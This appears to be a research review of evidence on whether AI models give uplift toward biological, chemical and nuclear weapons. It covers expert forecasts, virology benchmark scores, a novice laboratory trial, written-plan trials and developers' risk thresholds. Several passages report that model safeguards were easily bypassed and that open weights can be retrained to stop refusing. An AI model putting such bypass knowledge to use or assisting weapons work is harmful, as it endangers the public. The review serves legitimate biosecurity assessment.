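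The 0.4% also belongs to the influenza scenario. The study's abstract, as published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports a rise to 1.5% if AI matches the virologists and, three sentences later, a return to 0.4%. A reader could easily conclude that safeguards took the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. TIME describes the 0.4% as the risk of "an AI-enabled pandemic", but the figure covers every human-caused epidemic of that size, with or without AI.

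In late 2026 neither set of measures is fully in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology tasks. The experts had this kind of protection in mind, but it works only while the company controls the model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) introduces a large American model whose weights anyone can download. Beam refuses or deflects an average of 88.9% of harmful requests across several kinds of harm. But people who have the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, which is presumably why the experts' scenario required leading models to be closed.

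*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* recounts that screening of DNA orders has been largely voluntary for decades. In one of its examples, a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequately checking the buyer. The Biden administration made federal research funding conditional on buying from companies that screen, and the Trump administration followed with an executive order that emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. Funding conditions only affect researchers who depend on federal money, so an attacker could avoid them by paying privately. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* finds that few suppliers have adopted checks on either orders or buyers, largely because of cost.

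The 0.4% estimate therefore applies to a world with stricter measures than today's. Today's partial measures probably reduce the risk by less, but how much less can't be determined from the experts' answers.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with outside virologists. Jasper Götting and colleagues described it in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and many include an image. They focus on knowledge that people tend to learn through laboratory work rather than from textbooks. An answer is marked correct only if it includes every correct statement listed and no incorrect ones.

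That strict marking helps to explain why people score so low. Virologists with internet access, answering questions chosen to suit their specialities, averaged 22.1%. Reflection AI reports an expert average of 21.1% on the questions without images.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44%, better than 94% of the virologists. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* also cites this result. The bar in the forecasting study was the best result among five teams, whose members could pool what they knew, so it was higher than the average virologist's score. The institute and SecureBio compared o3 with these teams and found that it matched the best of them.

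Most participants had not expected this until after 2030, but it happened about two months after the survey closed. The speed of AI progress excuses their error much less than it might seem to, because strong models already existed when they answered. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public collection of scores, lists OpenAI's o1, released in early December 2024, at 35%, well above the average virologist. But SecureBio had not yet published any results, so participants had to guess how good existing models were as well as how fast they would improve. They seem to have misjudged existing models at least as much as the pace of improvement.

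The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, which concerns long written questions on biological threats. Most experts had expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

Scores have continued to rise, though not dramatically. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48% in November 2025, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025–2026* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperform human experts in the experts' own areas. In 2026, SecureBio evaluated a pre-release model that scored higher on the test than any other model it had tried. An open model is among the top scorers in the comparison that Reflection AI published in November 2026. Developers still use the test, and Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes it among the biological evaluations.

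Some scores understate a model's knowledge because the model refuses to answer. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related tests of human pathology and molecular biology, but outscored the pre-release model on the questions they answered. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that its safeguards, which a clever user can bypass, are working.

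### Had the risk already risen?

The experts said that the risk would be five times as high if AI matched the virologists, and AI has matched them. Taken at face value, their answers imply that the yearly risk for 2028 is now about 1.5%. But passing the test may have meant less than the experts assumed when it still seemed years away. TIME's headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely", is too broad because chatbots don't make natural pandemics more likely.

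There are good arguments for the higher figure. The experts chose it before they knew the test's result, which gives some protection against the common tendency to dismiss a milestone once a machine reaches it. There is also a plausible mechanism. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, told TIME that safety experts have long seen troubleshooting as a significant bottleneck for terrorists who want a biological weapon. Someone with a written protocol but no experience gets stuck when an experiment fails, and a virologist's help then could matter more than any amount of published information. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports a similar argument from the research group Epoch AI, that this test is more informative about real risk than other biology benchmarks are.

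*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti, a co-author of the forecasting study, separately estimates a similar increase in the risk from lone attackers. It multiplies the number of people in various groups by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic. With capable AI, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to about 981,000. The yearly risk rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newcomers are less inclined to try than the specialists. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

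This support is weaker than it looks because the institute helped run the review, so the two efforts are not independent. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI is also wide, from 0.15% to 13%. More importantly, Righetti assumes that AI has taught many more graduates to make a virus. A language model's correct answers to virology questions don't necessarily mean that it has taught people to do this.

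The case for the lower figure starts from that gap. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which appeared in December 2024 as the survey began, argued that information is not enough to cause harm, because someone must also physically make and release a pathogen. The first large trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work is consistent with this view. Novices with the models of mid-2025, by which time o3 had matched the virologists, completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. A novice may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may be unable to describe it well enough to get useful advice. The trial is weak evidence about trained biologists, who would ask better questions, but much of the concern about AI troubleshooting is that it would let people without training do this work.

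The experts may also have had the wrong kind of system in mind when they estimated the risk. If a capability seems ten years away, it is natural to picture it in a system that is ten years more advanced in every respect. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. Language models are far more general than Deep Blue, but o3 in April 2025 was still probably a much weaker assistant than the one participants pictured when they answered 1.5%. Their error about timing is therefore also a reason to doubt their risk estimate.

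The most direct evidence is the institute's later survey, for which Parry and colleagues recruited 77 forecasters after August 2025, when o3's result had been public for months. If passing the test had raised informed opinion from 0.3% to 1.5%, this panel should have started near 1.5%. Its median started at 0.3%, even though the survey defined an outbreak slightly more broadly, and fell to 0.2% after the novices' results. The forecasters were not necessarily the same people as in the earlier survey, and some may not have heard of the test or may have counted on safeguards. Still, a median of 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts in general thought the test had been passed and the risk had therefore risen to 1.5%.

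The evidence suggests that o3's score meant less than the participants had assumed. The 1.5% forecast makes most sense for AI that actually gives many more people the practical help of a virologist, whereas the test measures only whether a model has the knowledge to do so. The fivefold increase would then be premature for the models of 2025, but it could still be right for later ones, which know more and can guide a user through much longer tasks. SecureBio is cautious about its own test, and its *2025 in Review* calls it an open question how benchmark results translate into changes in real-world risk.

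Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, drew a more modest conclusion than the headline, telling TIME that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk". The institute also told the magazine that it planned to ask the same experts the questions again. Their new answers would help distinguish between the two explanations. Experts who raised their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% would be confirming what they had said about the test, while those who stayed at 0.3% would have to explain what they had expected a model with that score to be able to do.

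## The laboratory trial with novices and the forecasts of its result

Active Site ran its trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Before Active Site released the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them and to say how different outcomes would change their estimates of epidemic risk.

### How the trial worked

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that no participant had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Active Site paid them by the hour to attend 39 four-hour sessions.

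An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course in using such models. The second group could use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. These models ran without the safety filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result. The organisers blocked all AI tools for the internet-only group. Neither group could use email or messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post questions.

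The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They stood in for the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped pay for the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. A result showing little uplift suits its members. However, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, and they say funders had no authority over the design.

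### Nine successes among 153 people

Five of the people with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, compared with four of those who also had models (5.2%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a large reduction in success to a bit more than a doubling.

Nine successes are very few for a comparison. If models doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, the group without models would still do better in about one in twelve trials of this size. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for a 90% chance of detecting an effect, but that assumed the success rates their pilot work had led them to expect, which were 18.8% without models and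 40.4% with them.

The trial is much better evidence against large effects. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13% for their success rate. The results are also hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about seven percentage points over the internet alone. A fivefold uplift is very unlikely for similar novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks.

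Results on single tasks, which Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* sets out, were slightly more favourable to the models:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
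| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did worse overall partly because its successes at the two tasks were spread across different people. About 14 of its members produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the internet group, about nine produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. With the same number of successes at each task, the group with models would have been ahead if two more of its members had done both.

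The clearest difference was in growing cells, though it could be due to chance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 80% with the models and 62.5% without them (P = 0.025). One result that strong would not be very surprising by chance when researchers test several tasks, but the chat transcripts make a real benefit plausible. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

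Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them more people succeeded with models than without. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because a person who gets further in a task adds to the count at every step along the way. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The same calculation turns the observed 0.79 for the core tasks into 1.32, because it assumes that models have similar effects on different tasks and so gives weight to the better results on the other tasks. That assumption is reasonable, and a modest benefit is probably the best guess, but it is still quite possible that models gave no benefit.

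### What 77 forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median predictions for the share completing all three core tasks were as follows, with the biosecurity experts between the other two groups:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
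| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group was not clearly wrong, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The 27% forecast for the other group was clearly too high. At that rate, about 21 people would have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would be around one in a million. The superforecasters' 16% was also too high.

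The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off for both groups in the trial, possibly because the beginners they know are students with a supervisor nearby, whereas the trial participants had nobody to ask. Even with access to its own pilot tests, Active Site planned for almost the same success rate with models as the virologists predicted. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between the groups of forecasters are noisy, and none of their comparisons was statistically significant at the usual level. A single trial is also weak evidence that generalists understand laboratory work better than virologists do.

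The ranking also depends on whether forecasters are judged on the success rates they predicted or on how much they expected models to multiply success. The virologists' medians imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, the superforecasters' by 2 and the whole panel's by 2.25. These are ratios of two medians, so they may not match any one person's view. All three lie inside the trial's confidence interval, and the virologists' is the closest to the combined estimate of 1.42. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the belief that a quarter of beginners could do this work with a chatbot, but only weak evidence against the belief that a chatbot doubles their chances.

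### How far the risk estimates moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

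Some of this change may not be about AI. Beginners without models also did worse than the median forecaster expected, which is a reason to think amateurs are less dangerous in general. The forecasters also saw one another's predictions before answering again, and their estimates of the risk ended up much closer together. Parry and colleagues' figures don't show how much of the change came from the trial and how much came from seeing the other predictions.

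The institute also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 5% of participants succeeded with the internet alone and 25% with models, and to 1.3% if half of participants succeeded. The 1.3% estimate is close to the 1.25% that the experts in the earlier epidemic forecast gave if half of non-experts could make influenza virus.

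These answers roughly fit a simple formula:

yearly outbreak risk (%) = 0.2 + *s* / 50,

where *s* is the percentage of novices who succeed with models. The formula gives 0.3% for a success rate of 5%, 0.7% for 25% and 1.2% for 50%. The constant 0.2% would be the risk from everything that doesn't depend on novices, such as laboratory accidents, states and trained biologists. On this reading, a fivefold uplift only about doubles the total because novices account for about a third of the risk to begin with.

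The panel's first answers do not fit the formula, though. The median forecaster expected 27% of the group with models to succeed. The formula gives a risk of about 0.7% for that success rate and 0.3% for the actual rate of 5.2%, but the panel's median risk estimate was 0.3% before the result and 0.2% after it.

As in the earlier epidemic forecast, participants may have given higher answers partly because they took the imagined result as a sign of faster AI progress, or simply because it sounded alarming. The panel responded only slightly to real evidence, and that response may predict how these forecasters would react to the next trial better than their hypothetical answers do.

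### Whether better models would have changed the result

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the models its participants used are now more than a year old. This matters much more if the beginners failed because of bad advice than if they lacked manual skill, and there is now some evidence that bad advice caused many of the failures.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on the DNA task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them, which they could do on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with access to models who ordered materials appeared to have chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so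 lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

Many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that only 29 people used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The study also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that these models handle badly written questions better.

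As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had used a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task. A third of those who actually completed it also completed the other two core tasks. At that rate, around eight of the 77 would have completed all three, or about 11% instead of 5.2%.

This estimate may be too high, because people who chose a workable plan were probably also better in the laboratory. It also leaves out any help that newer models might give with the other tasks. Still, correcting the models' worst known mistake would not by itself have raised the result to the 16% that the superforecasters expected, let alone 27%.

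### Whether the participants used the models well

A trial like this measures a model and its user together. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, argues in an essay for METR (2026) that the trial may underestimate what models can do in the real world because many participants were slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might be the easiest way for a beginner to show what went wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* found a large uplift for novices on tasks that needed only a computer.

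Participants did use the models, sending an average of 23 messages a day, but those who used them more were not measurably better at growing cells. The model group's confidence that the models had helped fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

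Such skills, which people find hard to put into words, are often called tacit knowledge. In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that policymakers rely too much on tacit knowledge for protection. They distinguish basic techniques, which they think a beginner can learn alone in weeks, from an expert's ability to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. Without any AI, 55% of people managed to grow cells, which supports their claim about basic techniques. Their other evidence, such as the thousands of students who enter biology competitions, is weaker because most students have teachers.

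Conditions in the trial were harder than a real attacker's in some ways and easier in others. Participants had only 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas a determined person might spend a year. But they had a fully equipped laboratory, supplied materials, and AI models without safety filters. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues say that their result is not an estimate of the worst case.

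### Whether novices are the right people to test

Trained biologists start much closer to being able to do harm, so a small uplift might matter more for them than a large one for novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of models on participants' success at growing cells depended on prior experience. But they had excluded everyone with more than two weeks of experience, so we can infer almost nothing from this about people with a degree in virology.

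Novices are still worth testing because there are so many of them. The trial is evidence against the idea that 2025 models could add many people to the small number who can already make a virus. It didn't test whether AI makes existing experts more dangerous, and Righetti accepts that it directly addresses only one route to harm. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

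### The forecast for a repeat

The forecasters had overestimated the models by a factor of five in the 2025 trial. After seeing the result, they expected almost no change within a year. The median forecaster predicted that 7% of the group with models would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the predictions for 2026 ranged from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77.

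Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, but no repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Righetti would like the trial repeated every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. He considers finding good staff a bigger obstacle than money.

Until then, the transcript study is the best available evidence on the 7% forecast, and it suggests that the forecast is too low. If better advice on a single task could bring the success rate to around 11%, the 2026 models could already be at the level the panel expected for 2030. A repeat of the same size might not settle this. If the true rate were 7%, eleven or more successes among 77 people would happen only about one time in fifty, so a result that high would be good evidence against the forecast. Eight successes would fit either 7% or 11%. Active Site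 would need about 300 people using models, four times as many as in 2025, to distinguish reliably between those two rates.

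## Other tests of AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Active Site's participants had to make something that worked. In most other tests of AI help with weapons, people write a plan or answer questions, and graders mark the result. These tests are cheaper and safer than laboratory work, and since 2025 they have usually shown much larger effects.

### Two trials from early 2024

The early view that chatbots added little rested largely on two studies from January 2024. At RAND, Christopher Mouton and colleagues gave twelve small teams seven weeks to write plans for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight could also use one of two language models. Graders found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were, and rated all the plans between untenable and problematic.

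OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

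Both studies were too small to rule out a moderate effect. RAND had only four teams without a model, and OpenAI had about 25 people in each group it compared. Many people found the results reassuring because the differences were small and RAND judged that the models mostly repeated what was already online. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

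### Written plans and computer tasks

Anthropic found a much bigger difference in a trial for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a safety comparison of AI companies, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on key steps. People with Opus 4 scored about 63% and those with only the internet about 25%, a ratio of 2.53.

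That ratio compares marks, so it doesn't mean that 2.5 times as many people could obtain a weapon. The groups were also so small that a few unusually strong or weak planners could have changed the ratio considerably. The Future of Life Institute listed no uplift trials for the six other developers it examined. One of them, OpenAI, ran a trial in 2024, but that trial was presumably too old to count.

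*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covered eight sets of computer-based questions and design tasks. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked under one condition, usually on a single task. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with models, a large gain of roughly 3.4-fold. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

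On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, compared with 22% for expert virologists. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. This comparison is probably unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Most of the novices who answered written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. The researchers point out that this gave the novices little reason to cheat. It also gave those without a model little reason to keep working on hard questions.

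### The British government's findings

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents two years of tests by a government body that examines leading models. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) for those with a model as for those using only the internet. The institute does not give group sizes or success rates, and the practical effect depends heavily on the success rate without a model. For example, 4.7 times the odds would raise a 2% success rate to about 9%, and a 20% rate to 54%.

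The institute also tests whether models can work out why an experiment has failed. The best models score almost 90% higher than human experts, who average 44% on the biology questions. By mid-2025, models had also overtaken experts on questions that include photographs like those a beginner might take.

Its most relevant finding for the dispute over laboratory skills is also its least detailed. The UK AI Security Institute writes that in internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to ...", and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This gives some support to the view that written advice carries over to practical work, but it doesn't establish that the model improved novices' chances. A few of Active Site's novices completed hard tasks with no AI at all. Persistent people may also ask more questions and succeed more often, whether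 or not the answers help them. Active Site did not find that novices who used AI more were measurably better at growing cells.

Many of these trials used models without safeguards, so they measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Getting past them does not seem to have been difficult in mid-2025. In the study of computer-based tasks, where participants used ordinary models, 89.6% of those with access to the models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Bypassing one model's safeguards took an expert ten minutes, but bypassing those of another model released six months later took more than seven hours.

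### Why the effects are larger on paper

Active Site tested largely the same models that novices used in the study of computer-based tasks, but it found no detectable uplift on its core laboratory tasks. The larger effects in the computer-based study therefore can't be due to better models.

One reason is that a model can produce a written answer by itself. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Those novices would have done better by copying the model's answers without understanding them. In a lab test, a written answer can't replace a living cell culture.

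Some of the gain on written tasks may also come from help with finding the right information. On one long virology task, novices did no better with models (53%) than without them (58%). The researchers think this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so participants only had to interpret it. Omitted instructions and some model refusals also affected this task, so the result is only suggestive. But if the explanation is right, a patient person might eventually match some of the uplift on other tasks by searching without a model.

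Graders also give marks for partly correct plans, but a single mistake can make an experiment fail. Suppose that a plan has ten essential parts and that a planner gets each one right 63% of the time. The average mark would be 63%, but only about 1% of the plans would be entirely correct. Novices also have trouble noticing mistakes. When participants with models in the computer-based study said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Acting on such a mistake in a laboratory can waste weeks.

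The wording of the questions also matters. Hong and colleagues note that experts write most benchmark questions and use technical language, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask. This difference should matter less as models get better at handling badly phrased questions. The difficulty of noticing errors may last longer, because it depends partly on what the user knows.

### What the developers conclude

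AI companies use such tests to decide how much protection a model needs. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. It says it did this as a precaution because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. In 2026 it treated Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

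Anthropic describes what passing CB-1 means more strongly in some places than in others. In the summary of its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed section, it calls this "difficult to say with full confidence" and says it has treated such models conservatively. In a post about Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that it could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". The cautious version fits the evidence best, because these judgements are based on plans, expert ratings and automated tests rather than on novices producing anything.

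For CB-2, the company relies mainly on small exercises with trained people, including these:

| Model | Task | People with the model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Plan an attack with a new chemical agent | 7 chemists | 3 people with only the internet | "Significant" uplift |
| Mythos 5 | Plan a catastrophic biological attack | 5 teams of 3 | None reported | Moderate to high self-rated help, but critical gaps in every plan |
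| Mythos 5 | Protect a crop from an engineered disease | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Two of three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair |
| Mythos 5.1 | The same crop task | 5 biologists, each with an AI expert | Specialists against generalists, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead |

Anthropic calls the first crop exercise the strongest sign in any single evaluation that Mythos 5 might meet CB-2, because the model seemed to cancel out the specialists' advantage. But generalists would take the top two of the six places one time in five by chance. The pairs had 16 hours for work that graders estimated would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI. No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is an expert guess rather than a measurement.

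The expert reviewers were more consistent about Mythos 5's weaknesses. They found it good at combining published knowledge, but said it proposed overcomplicated designs, planned too optimistically and recovered poorly from its own errors. With Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. This suggests that AI more readily helps people who already have expertise than it makes up for a lack of it.

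Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for the November model. No report from its planning exercise has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, though 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in the time allowed without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody knows what score would have counted as passing. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the judgement on Mythos 5.1, also points out how much that judgement depends on tests with human participants. Such tests are closer to real use than a quiz, but five or six pairs are too few to distinguish one model from the next.

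The CB-2 threshold has also changed. The system card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, defined it as the ability to "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, many models already met this definition by making people more productive, and expected to revise the wording. The later version requires a model to replace scarce experts. This is clearer but harder to meet, and a model that falls short can still be dangerous. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-funded expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success".

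OpenAI used similar reasoning in July 2025, when it began treating its most capable systems as "High" risk for biology and chemistry, starting with ChatGPT agent. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but was being cautious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is not a finding about weapons of mass destruction.

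Google DeepMind has been slower to declare that a model has passed a threshold. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes CBRN weapons among its four main areas of risk, and the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level for them. In 2026 the company added an earlier stage. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a risk that is significant but not yet critical can now trigger an assessment and protective measures.

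The companies' ratings are hard to compare because each company sets its own thresholds and grades its own models. The companies also have mixed incentives, because declaring that a model has passed a threshold forces them to block some legitimate biologists but also advertises how capable the model is. The test results and reported weaknesses in these documents are more useful than the ratings for estimating the risk of an attack.

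### Are production and delivery still the bottleneck?

Sceptics argue that a better plan matters little if the planner still can't produce a weapon or use it effectively. They usually cite the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had money, trained chemists and its own production site. But its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, and its biological attacks failed.

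This argument depends on how many of the people who can do the laboratory work can already plan it, as well as on production being difficult. Suppose that ten people in a thousand could do the laboratory work, and that AI raises the share of the thousand who can write an adequate plan from 40% to 100%. If planning and laboratory skill are unrelated, the number of people with both rises from four to ten, an increase of 150%. If nine of the ten capable laboratory workers could already plan, it rises from nine to ten, an increase of 11%. The sceptics' view is strongest if the second case is more realistic, which seems plausible for biology because people usually learn to plan experiments while learning to carry them out.

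The developers' own tests give the sceptics some support. The five teams planning a biological attack with Mythos 5 reported the least help with acquisition and production. But they reported the most help with delivery and dissemination, so AI may help more with one of the two supposed bottlenecks than with the other. The evidence on delivery is weak, however, because the teams rated the help themselves and no one tested whether their delivery plans would work.

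The main reply is that the planner and the laboratory worker don't have to be the same person. A group can recruit someone with the skill it lacks, and a trained biologist may need help only with an unfamiliar specialty. AI can also help with the practical work if its advice on failed experiments is good enough. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording doesn't establish whether the scientists wanted a weapon, but the report shows that the users who worry developers include trained people.

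States are another such group. Anthropic believes a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5 without its biological safeguards, for instance by stealing the model, but doesn't think such states are prioritising this. A state that already has laboratories and staff would face fewer production problems than a lone attacker.

The bottleneck argument is therefore a good reason to discount written tests when estimating the danger from lone novices, but a much weaker one for teams with laboratory experience. Researchers can't settle the matter by testing the whole process, as they can with a cyberattack in a simulated computer network. This supports the view in SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that dangerous capabilities are harder to observe and measure in biology than in cybersecurity.

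### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is far less public evidence on chemical weapons. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic consulted two experts in chemical weapons and more than a dozen in biology. In the later trial of Mythos 5, the comparison group had only three people, so one unusually good or bad participant could have changed the result. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search.

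The experts who examined Mythos 5 rated its help with chemical weapons higher than the typical rating in biology, so the lack of chemistry tests doesn't mean that AI helps less in that field. They also reported errors in its calculations and said its instructions for larger-scale production would still require trained chemists. The plans looked plausible on paper, but the model could not solve the problems of scale.

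Researchers probably concentrate on biology because pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread. The scenarios for Mythos Preview reflect this difference, since biological ones had to be significantly worse than COVID-19 and chemical ones only had to exceed 3,000 casualties. A chemical attack of that size would fall far short of the 100,000-death threshold that forecasters used for epidemics. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the most plausible chemical attacks from forecasts with high harm thresholds.

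Public tests of whether AI can help with radiological and nuclear weapons are even rarer. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has a long section on chemical and biological evaluations but none on radiological or nuclear ones. This scarcity is largely due to secrecy. The United States classifies most information about nuclear weapon design, so a public test with an answer key could reveal secrets. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, which can test models without publishing its findings.

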